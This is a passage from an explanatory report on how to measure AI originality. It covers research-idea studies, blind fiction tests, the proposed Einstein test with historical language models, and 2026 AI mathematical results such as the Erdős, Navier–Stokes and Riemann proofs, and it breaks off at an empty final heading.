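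Patel and colleagues' data show that models are becoming more alike, but don't establish their suggestion that models are becoming less creative. If every model got better at finding the best unusual use for a brick, their answers would also converge. This similarity is a serious problem for a publisher who wants a hundred different novels but, like shared errors, it is weak evidence about the intelligence of any one model.

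### Research ideas before and after the work

Research ideas are a more demanding test because experts can judge whether an idea is useful as well as new. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, to write or review ideas. An AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, but the reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from people, rated the AI's final ideas as more novel than the experts'.

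The researchers then tested whether the ideas worked. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the experts'. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. These are the average scores out of ten:

| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
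|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the work was done, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those for the experts' on all four measures. Reviewers could then look at the results, whereas before the work they had to guess whether a method would succeed, and the AI's proposals apparently sounded more promising.

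The experts' ideas scored higher in the end, but with only 43 projects the difference wasn't statistically significant. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the difference is significant on every measure except novelty. But counting them that way overstates the evidence, because each project had four or five reviews, and reviews of the same project aren't independent.

A cautious reading is that the AI's ideas were about as novel as those of ordinary experts and perhaps less useful. That is far beyond most people, who couldn't propose an experiment in this field. These results don't show that the AI matched experts at their best, because the experts in the 2024 study typically ranked their submissions around the top 43% of their own past ideas.

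The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, so newer models may do considerably better. The 2026 studies don't test whether they do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the spread of models' ideas with the spread of ideas in human papers. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) measures how widely models explore while running their own experiments, but not whether wider exploration leads to better results.

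### Blind tests of fiction

In fiction, the result depends on who is reading and how the model was prepared. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduates of leading American writing programmes and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Readers chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

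When the models had only instructions and examples, the 28 readers with writing degrees strongly preferred the human prose, while the 516 general readers preferred the AI's. Once ChatGPT had been trained further on the complete works of individual authors, the readers with writing degrees chose the AI's passage for quality about 58% of the time, and the general readers about 70%. The general readers barely agreed with one another, so their preference is real on average but is weak evidence about any particular passage.

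Deena Skolnick Weisberg's team at Villanova University followed with a larger study in August 2026. The team gave 1,682 readers three stories written by people and three that AI had generated from those stories, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报. Readers struggled to tell the two kinds apart and often rated the AI versions higher, at least until they learned who had written each story (Mehrotra, 2026, *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*).

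These results are impressive evidence of skill at prose, but weaker evidence of originality. The Villanova AI started from a story that a person had invented. Chakrabarty's models imitated authors with established styles, and the instructions specified the content. In Boden's terms, the machines were exploring a style. Neither study tested whether a model could create a style that other writers would want to imitate.

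Researchers can't avoid these problems by letting AI do the judging. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in blind ratings, an AI judge strongly favoured AI-written stories, but human judges did not share that preference. AGC-Bench relies on AI judges for 24 of its task sets. Beaty and colleagues corrected for how harsh each judge was, but this can't remove a preference that all the judges share.

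### What an hour's judgement misses

None of these tests can show whether an idea will prove valuable. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900, so a panel of his contemporaries would probably have given him a low score for excitement. Si's reviewers spent an average of 52 minutes on each finished project. Their scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated, so even experts who read a proposal carefully predicted its outcome poorly.

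The tests also supply the question. A person asked to list uses for a brick doesn't have to find a problem to work on, but much of a scientist's originality lies in picking one that others have overlooked. To test this ability, researchers would have to let people and machines choose their own projects, give them the same time and money, and wait several years to see which results other people used.

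## The Einstein test: can an AI rediscover relativity from earlier knowledge?

If researchers test an AI on a discovery that people have already made, they don't have to wait years to learn whether its idea was valuable. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. The theory explains gravity as the bending of space and time by matter and energy. Hassabis said that an AI that could do this would be AGI, according to Asia Business Daily. At the time, he thought AGI would probably arrive after 2030. Later that year, he expected it within two to three years and still recommended the test, as reported by Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

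An AI trained on today's internet has read thousands of explanations of general relativity, so producing another doesn't show that it could have discovered the theory. Hassabis's proposal and others like it, known as the Einstein test, are attractive because an AI that had read nothing written after 1911 would have to find the theory itself.

### A fuller protocol

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld published a more detailed version in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. It works like this:

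1. The developers give a testing team the AI's design and training method.
2. A committee of experts then chooses a past discovery and collects everything people knew before it. The AI trains only on this collection and can consult it again during the test.
3. The testers describe the problem that scientists faced at the time, without hinting at which facts turned out to be crucial.
4. The AI can ask for experimental results. A team of experts supplies them if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them. If the experiment wasn't feasible then, the AI can design another one, and the team carries it out.
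5. The test ends when the AI says it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. It passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

Because the experts choose the discovery after they receive the design, developers can't tailor the AI to it. But this makes the test expensive, since each new discovery requires training a new AI from scratch with its own cutoff date. Benrimoh and colleagues leave open how much time the AI gets and how many discoveries it must make. If an AI passes, they suggest giving it all of today's knowledge and asking it for a new breakthrough.

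### Where the test can go wrong

The cutoff date determines how much of the discovery the AI still has to make. Einstein published special relativity, his theory of how motion affects measurements of time and distance, in 1905. In 1907 he added the equivalence principle, which says that a person in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. He later called this "the happiest thought of my life". An AI with a 1911 cutoff could read about the principle, but would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and then find the right equations. To test whether an AI could come up with the principle itself, researchers would need a cutoff of about 1906. *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes a version with a 1901 cutoff and special relativity as the target, which it also attributes to Hassabis.

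The collection may also leave out things Einstein could read. Two of the largest historical models, described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), were trained almost entirely on English text. Einstein and most of the physicists he argued with published in German, and the mathematics of curvature that he needed appeared mainly in German, French and Italian. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of the text in Luo and colleagues' collection. Scanning software also misreads old books. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text transcribed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%.

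Later knowledge can also leak into the model. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. A model also needs further training before it can hold a conversation, and researchers often use a modern AI for that. Levine and colleagues had Claude models grade their model's answers and chat with it, and an early version answered in listicles. Luo and colleagues more strictly allowed only training answers whose words came from a historical passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

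Both teams checked for leaks by measuring how well their models predicted descriptions of events after the training cutoff. A model trained on no later text should predict these less accurately. This test can reveal widespread leaks, but it could miss a single footnote about curved space, which might be enough to give away the answer.

The testers can also give the answer away. If they ask the AI to explain why Mercury's orbit slowly turns, they reveal which anomaly matters. Astronomers had known about this anomaly since the nineteenth century and had looked for a hidden planet to explain it. Describing Einstein's thought experiment about a lift would give away even more.

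Finally, judges have to decide what counts as success. Einstein's final equations, from 25 November 1915, are

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

where the left side describes the curvature of space and time and the right side describes matter and energy. Two weeks earlier he had published a version without the middle term. The two versions agree in empty space, so on 18 November he could correctly calculate Mercury's orbit before he had the right equations. A judge who asked only for Mercury's orbit would have passed the unfinished theory, and a judge who demanded formal equivalence would have failed it.

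Einstein would have failed the ACM protocol even earlier. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published the wrong equations, and Einstein defended them for about two years. Benrimoh and colleagues would end the test when the AI insists on a wrong answer, so a fair version should let the AI revise its answer.

A success criterion can also be too easy to meet. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives the example of a simplified description that turns every state of a physical system into zero. Its next value is perfectly predictable, because zero always follows zero, but it contains no information about the system. It passed a standard check on simplified descriptions for 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second check, which tested whether a description preserved measurable quantities, rejected it every time.

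### The models so far

The most direct attempt seems to be Machina Mirabilis, a model by the independent researcher Michael Hla. It has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) written before 1900. Hla told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and about Einstein's lift, the thought experiment that led Einstein to general relativity. It once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which resembles the light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905. But it didn't develop the idea, and it mostly failed and imitated the language of old physics texts, according to 科技日报's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Nature*. Even a better answer would have been hard to interpret, because Hla had supplied Einstein's thought experiment.

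The larger model talkie, by Levine and colleagues, can't be used for Hassabis's test, because its training texts run to the end of 1930 and could include accounts of general relativity. Its creators want to see whether such models can anticipate later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. The model also contains information from after 1930 that it shouldn't. A smaller, earlier version had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the full model has some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

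Even so, models like talkie can sometimes go a little beyond what they have read. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked for new programs. The models got only very simple ones right. One model wrote a function to undo a cipher by changing a plus sign in the original function to a minus sign.

TypewriterLM, by Luo and colleagues, has a suitable cutoff for general relativity, 1913, but they built it mainly for research in the humanities, the social sciences and language processing. They also tested all three models on multiple-choice science questions from American schools, where guessing gets about 25% right:

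| Model | Parameters | Training text | Latest text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis (base model) | 3.3 billion | about 22 billion tokens | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 4 billion | about 36 trillion tokens | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

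The comparison is somewhat unfair because some questions concern things that nobody knew in 1900. But Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions. A model that can't do school science had no chance of discovering relativity, so we can't infer from its failure whether a stronger model could.

Today's frontier models are much larger. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter per token. For talkie, that is 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 1,900 times as many.

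Researchers can't build a historical model of that size because there isn't enough old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. So nobody can yet run Hassabis's test on a model as strong as the current best ones, at least with the usual training methods.

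Einstein needed far less text than language models do. Someone who read 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read only about 3 billion words in 30 years. Critics can reasonably count this against language models, but needing a lot of text is a different weakness from being unable to have a new idea.

### Invented physics and disguised history

Researchers can avoid both the shortage of old text and the risk of leaks by inventing a world with its own laws. A frontier model can then take the test unmodified, because the answer isn't in its training data. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) recommends using such worlds alongside historical tests.

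Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three worlds whose physics differs from ours. In one, force equals mass times speed, so a cart stops as soon as nobody pushes it. Another follows Aristotle's physics, and the third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas. Each model read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what happens in a world, worked out rules, restated them precisely, used them to predict new cases, and then reviewed its own work.

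The models passed 6 of 15 runs in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World they almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. When the models reviewed their own work, they reported no mistakes in at least two thirds of the runs that contained one. Newer models have replaced all three and may do better.

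These results suggest that the models could reason about unfamiliar physics but had trouble setting aside what they already knew. That difficulty is relevant because Einstein had to set aside Newton's idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone. But Zhang chose the observations and told the models to find the rules, whereas Einstein had to decide what needed explaining. For anyone setting a bar for AGI, a big advantage of invented worlds is that researchers can give the same ones to physics students and professors, to compare the machine with ordinary experts instead of with Einstein.

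An experiment with orbits similarly suggests that a model can make useful predictions without learning the underlying law. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model only on orbits from many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It learned something useful about the systems, but when the researchers looked for the law of gravity it was using, they found a different wrong law for each system, 科技日报 reports.

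*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a third approach, which is to disguise real history. A model with 20 billion parameters saw two competing explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. There were three historical episodes and two invented ones. In one condition the model saw the usual names, and in another it saw meaningless labels instead. With 12 attempts at each episode, guessing would get half of them right:

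| Episode | With names | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust, as the reason distant supernovae look faint | 67% | 42% |
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

The model seems to have remembered the history and been unable to judge the theories. Relativity was no exception, because the expression √(1 − v²) is recognizable even when the symbols are renamed. Excluding relativity, the model got only 17 of 48 disguised attempts right (35%).

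However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the model's score also fell sharply on the two invented episodes, which had no history to remember. Meaningful names probably helped it understand what each explanation was about, as they would help a person. The study also covers only five episodes and one fairly small model. Even a perfect score would show only that the model could choose between two theories that somebody else had thought of.

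### Can a language model make the leap?

Some researchers think language models would fail the Einstein test however large they were. Tom Zahavy, who works at Hassabis's company, argues this in *LLMs can't jump*. Zahavy (2026) reasons roughly as follows:

1. Einstein described discovery as a cycle. A scientist leaps from experience to basic assumptions, deduces their consequences, and checks those against experience.
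2. Einstein couldn't have found his assumptions by looking for patterns in data. Newton's theory fitted almost all the data, and the only known exception was Mercury's orbit.
3. He couldn't have deduced them either, because deduction has to start from assumptions.
4. So he needed a third kind of reasoning, called abduction, in which a person proposes an explanation for something surprising. Einstein did this by imagining how it would feel to fall off a roof or stand in an accelerating lift.
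5. Language models work with descriptions of the world and have no physical experience of it to imagine with. They therefore can't make the leap.

Zahavy grants that a model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. He also thinks a model might notice that Newton's idea of time conflicts with the theory of light. But the equivalence principle was in print by 1907, so an AI taking Hassabis's test, with its 1911 cutoff, would start with the assumption that Zahavy says it couldn't invent. It would still lack some of Einstein's other assumptions, such as the idea that falling objects follow the straightest possible paths through curved space and time. Even if Zahavy is right, though, a model might get much of the way to general relativity.

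Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Einstein may well have needed his physical imagination, but other physicists have made similar leaps without it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) gives the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts. He reached this idea through mathematics, without imagining any bodily sensation. Physicists later proposed that quarks have a property called "colour" because, without it, a particle they had already observed would have broken a rule of quantum mechanics.

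Balani and Panda also summarise two other replies. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a different, largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that the lift thought experiment isn't necessary to reach the equations, although Feynman's starting points weren't all available in 1911. Michael Farmer suggests that Einstein's insight may have been to recognise that two things physicists treated separately were the same, which a diagram could reveal just as well.

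Balani and Panda still think current models can't make such a discovery, but for a different reason. They argue that Planck changed the rules because the old theory predicted infinite energy, an error too serious to tolerate. They say a language model uses no more energy when it is wrong than when it is right, so nothing forces it to abandon a bad rule.

This explanation is less convincing than their criticism of Zahavy. Planck was mainly trying to explain a formula that fitted new measurements, and the prediction of infinite energy became famous only later. It is also unclear why an error has to use up physical energy. A programmer can make a model check its theory against data and start again whenever the theory fails, and a scientist's brain doesn't obviously use more energy when the scientist believes something false.

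These objections don't refute a more modest version of Zahavy's claim. Shalyt and colleagues argue that a computer can generate any number of new ideas, and that the hard part is judging which ones deserve years of work when nearly everyone thinks they are wrong. A few outstanding physicists have a feeling for this, but they rarely write down how they make these judgments, so models have little to learn from. In July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues could find no case of an AI supplying a successful new principle or a new mathematical framework in physics.

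That record may be changing. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a candidate framework for combining gravity with quantum mechanics in November. If the framework holds up, it would be strong evidence against the claim that models can't make the leap. But physicists already have several such candidates and haven't been able to confirm any of them by experiment. VentureBeat also says that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, which Shalyt and colleagues consider the hardest part of the work.

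AI's recent mathematical proofs make a broader version of Zahavy's proposal less plausible, but they don't settle whether the proposal itself is right, because he limits it to the physical sciences. Mullainathan, who doubts that current models can infer general laws from sparse data, told *Nature* that an AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős was a genuine conceptual advance.

### What a pass or a fail would show

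Almost no human would pass Hassabis's test. Thousands of physicists could read the same journals as Einstein in 1911, but only he found general relativity, and he needed years of work and Grossmann's help. David Hilbert, one of the greatest mathematicians of the time, came close to the same equations in 1915, but he started from Einstein's ideas. The other physicists had general intelligence, so an AI that failed the test could have it too.

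A pass would be much more informative, provided that nothing had leaked. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI is capable of discoveries this deep. If it is, it has a 50% chance of passing. If it isn't, it has a 5% chance of passing anyway, through a leak or an accidental hint. The chance that an AI that passes really has the ability is then

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

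If better filtering cuts the chance of an accidental pass to 0.5%, a pass would raise the judge's estimate from 10% to about 92%. A fail would lower it only to about 5%, with or without the better filtering. These numbers are invented, but they show why removing later knowledge matters so much.

Even a clean pass would be evidence of depth in physics, but not of breadth. A machine could discover general relativity without being able to follow a film or notice that a patient is frightened, so it might still fall short of Hassabis's own definition of AGI. He may think only a general mind could make such a discovery. That might be true, but people once thought the same about playing grandmaster-level chess.

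Researchers would learn more by testing an AI on several discoveries of varying difficulty than on relativity alone. Several people, including Julius Mayer, James Joule and Hermann von Helmholtz, worked out in the 1840s that energy is conserved, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. A discovery that several people make independently probably doesn't depend on one exceptional mind. An AI that made these discoveries but missed general relativity would still have shown a great deal of originality, and failing to make any of them would be more worrying than failing to match Einstein.

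## Judging the originality of AI's mathematical discoveries

The Einstein test uses old discoveries, so the answers may have leaked into the AI's training data. That risk is much lower when AI proves something nobody had proved before, as it did hundreds of times in 2026.

Some risk remains because people can be wrong about which problems are open. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, and AI tools helped to get about 100 of them marked as solved on a list that mathematicians keep. Most of this help was "a kind of souped-up literature search", according to Scientific American, in which the AI found published solutions that people had lost track of. In many other cases it combined known theorems, and in at least two it constructed an original proof with little human input.

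A judge therefore needs to know how a result came about, as well as whether it is true. These are the main questions to ask:

1. Who chose the problem? Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem more than 350 years after Pierre de Fermat stated it, so a great mathematician can work on someone else's question. But a company that tries thousands of problems and announces only its successes will look better than one that names its target first.
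2. Who supplied the decisive idea? A person may tell the machine which method to use, or the machine may give a person the missing step.
3. How much was search, and how much was a new concept? Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that no four fifth powers of positive whole numbers add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin had a computer try numbers until it found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. They refuted Euler without needing a new concept.
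4. How did people check it? An argument with an unrepaired gap proves nothing, however clever it is.
5. What did experts learn from it? A good new idea usually helps people solve other problems too.

### Erdős's question about dots

If four dots are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, four of the six pairs of dots are exactly 1 apart. Squashing the square into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles raises that to five pairs. In 1946 Erdős asked how many such pairs are possible with *n* dots.

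A large square grid does fairly well. If neighbouring dots are 1 apart, each dot away from the edge has four partners at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. If the grid shrinks until five steps make one unit, a dot three steps across and four steps up is also exactly 1 away, by Pythagoras' theorem. Each inner dot then has 12 partners, which makes about 6*n* pairs. With 65 steps to the unit, each inner dot has 36 partners. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than grids like these.

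On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had refuted the conjecture. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes this as the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

The model could not have found this counterexample by trial and error. Erdős's conjecture is about how the number of pairs grows as the number of dots increases without limit, so no single drawing refutes it. The model needed a general method for arranging ever more dots and a proof that the method works.

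A week later, human researchers adapted the proof's central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. This is good evidence that the proof contained a real idea. It also fits Sendhil Mullainathan's view that the result was a genuine conceptual advance built on existing ideas. In Margaret Boden's terms, the model combined familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as much of the best human mathematics does.

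### Who solved Navier–Stokes?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that only one of the seven had been solved by the start of 2026.

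On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a fluid can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours, or about a century of nonstop work for one agent. The number of agents doesn't tell us how new the idea was, even if the effort sounds like an enormous search. A thousand people could work on a problem for years and still need a new concept to solve it.

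Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

Even a rumour about a method can save months of work. Suppose twenty approaches look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a month to explore. A team with no hint would need ten and a half months on average to find the right one, while a team that had heard which one it was would need one month. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a human plan very quickly, but if OpenAI is right, they may also have found the plan. Outsiders would need complete records of the agents' instructions and work to judge between these accounts.

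In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. This result is stronger because in the earlier proof the force could be designed to cause the blowup. It doesn't settle who first had the idea behind OpenAI's proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628, which is only 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the formula's error always stays small. For any number *x* above 2,657, the error is less than

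√*x* × ln *x* / 8π

which is about 550 when *x* is a million. (Riemann's own version concerns the points where a function called zeta equals zero.) Many mathematicians considered this the most important open problem in their subject.

Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters had expected a proof in the 2040s when asked in July, and around 2035 a week before the announcement.

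This result is especially informative because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of very advanced AI. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who says that one could earlier have suspected AI of solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That suspicion is much less plausible for a problem chosen beforehand.

It is harder to say who supplied the decisive idea. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a related but easier problem, counting the solutions of certain equations. His method builds a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there are at most 1,000 solutions. But some zeros count more than once, and the number of times a zero counts is called its multiplicity. For example, (*x* − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at 3.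 If every solution is a zero of multiplicity 20, a polynomial of degree 1,000 allows at most 50 solutions, so higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit.

Multiplicity is hard to find among the whole numbers because it would require something like differentiating them. Alpöge says in his announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces at length, that he planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the right place to try them. They then looked at chaining theta lifts, a known technique for carrying highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested using a chain of about √*X* lifts to study the primes up to *X*, or about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

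The timeline in the announcement begins on 6 October with a related result from OpenAI and ends 41 days later. So Stepanov, a rival company's AI, Alpöge and Claude all deserve some credit for the proof. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. That admission reduces his own credit somewhat but is good publicity for his employer, and nobody else could have described the collaboration so closely.

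In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), says Alpöge may be better than anyone else at getting AI to prove new theorems. Calegari doesn't know how much of this is due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power, but he suspects that both matter. Anthropic could find out more by giving the same model to other number theorists and by running it without a mathematician.

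### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. It was 17 million lines long. Even so, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after volunteers had confirmed four things:

1. The Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
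2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

The first and third checks matter because a program can correctly prove the wrong statement. Two of the checkers used for the fourth came with their own proof that they can't accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check that compiled all 175,187 files and found no errors.

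A conventional proof of this length would have been impossible to check. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician working on a different possible proof, has a 940-page manuscript that he says is far from ready. Human referees could easily spend months checking a manuscript that long.

So far, experts have learned much less from the Riemann proof than from the refutation of Erdős's conjecture. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright. People are making progress, though. Five days after the announcement, there was already a 76,000-line version of the proof, more than 200 times shorter than the original.

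### Four thousand problems at once

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contain solutions or partial progress on 372 problems, about one in eleven of the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model tried.

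OpenAI says that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of these results (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). This makes them better evidence than the Riemann proof of what AI can do without an expert's help. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't see how much help the other prompts contained.

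Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost about the same, all 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. The model made progress on one in eleven of the open problems it tried, and no mathematician has done that across so many fields.

Some of the results were wrong at first. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired fourteen others, although Leech and colleagues say such repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics. They found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

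A company's list of its successes may make it look better than it should, even when the company reveals how many problems it tried. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoids much of this bias by starting from the open problems that mathematical papers mention most often. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. The count includes work by people with heavy AI assistance, and widely mentioned problems aren't always important.

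djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's October release. So AI doesn't seem to depend on counterexamples any more than people do. These figures don't measure originality, however, because a counterexample can require a deep idea and a general proof can be routine.

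### Are the ideas new?

Mathematicians describe different kinds of novelty in the AI proofs they have looked at. Roman Sauer, who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used this trick, and two papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative, although an important ingredient came from Sauer's own work.

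The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to contain something less familiar. The conjecture concerns a puzzle in which you colour dots, and each line between two dots has a rule by which the colour at one end fixes the colour at the other. If you can obey every rule, the puzzle is easy, because one choice of colour determines the rest. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard if you must break even a tiny share of the rules. With enough colours, no fast method could reliably distinguish puzzles where you can obey almost all the rules from those where you can obey almost none. This would explain why nobody can find better approximate solutions to many practical problems.

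The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by her husband Scott Aaronson, quotes her reaction to OpenAI's proof. She says it "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a new way of writing information so that a spot check can detect errors. She calls it "alien craziness" and thinks there may still be a more natural proof, but she also thinks people can learn a lot from it.

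Another result on Aaronson's list answers a question he and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007, whether a quantum computer could quickly carry out every possible operation if it had the right source of answers to consult. OpenAI's model proved that it could. Most specialists had expected the opposite, so the model was evidently doing more than finding arguments for what experts already believed.

These are first impressions, as Aaronson wrote the day after the release, when people had understood hardly any of the proofs. The case for calling Moshkovitz's "bizarre code" a new concept will be much stronger if mathematicians find that it solves other problems, and weaker if it turns out to be a familiar construction in an odd notation.

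### A proof that nobody understands

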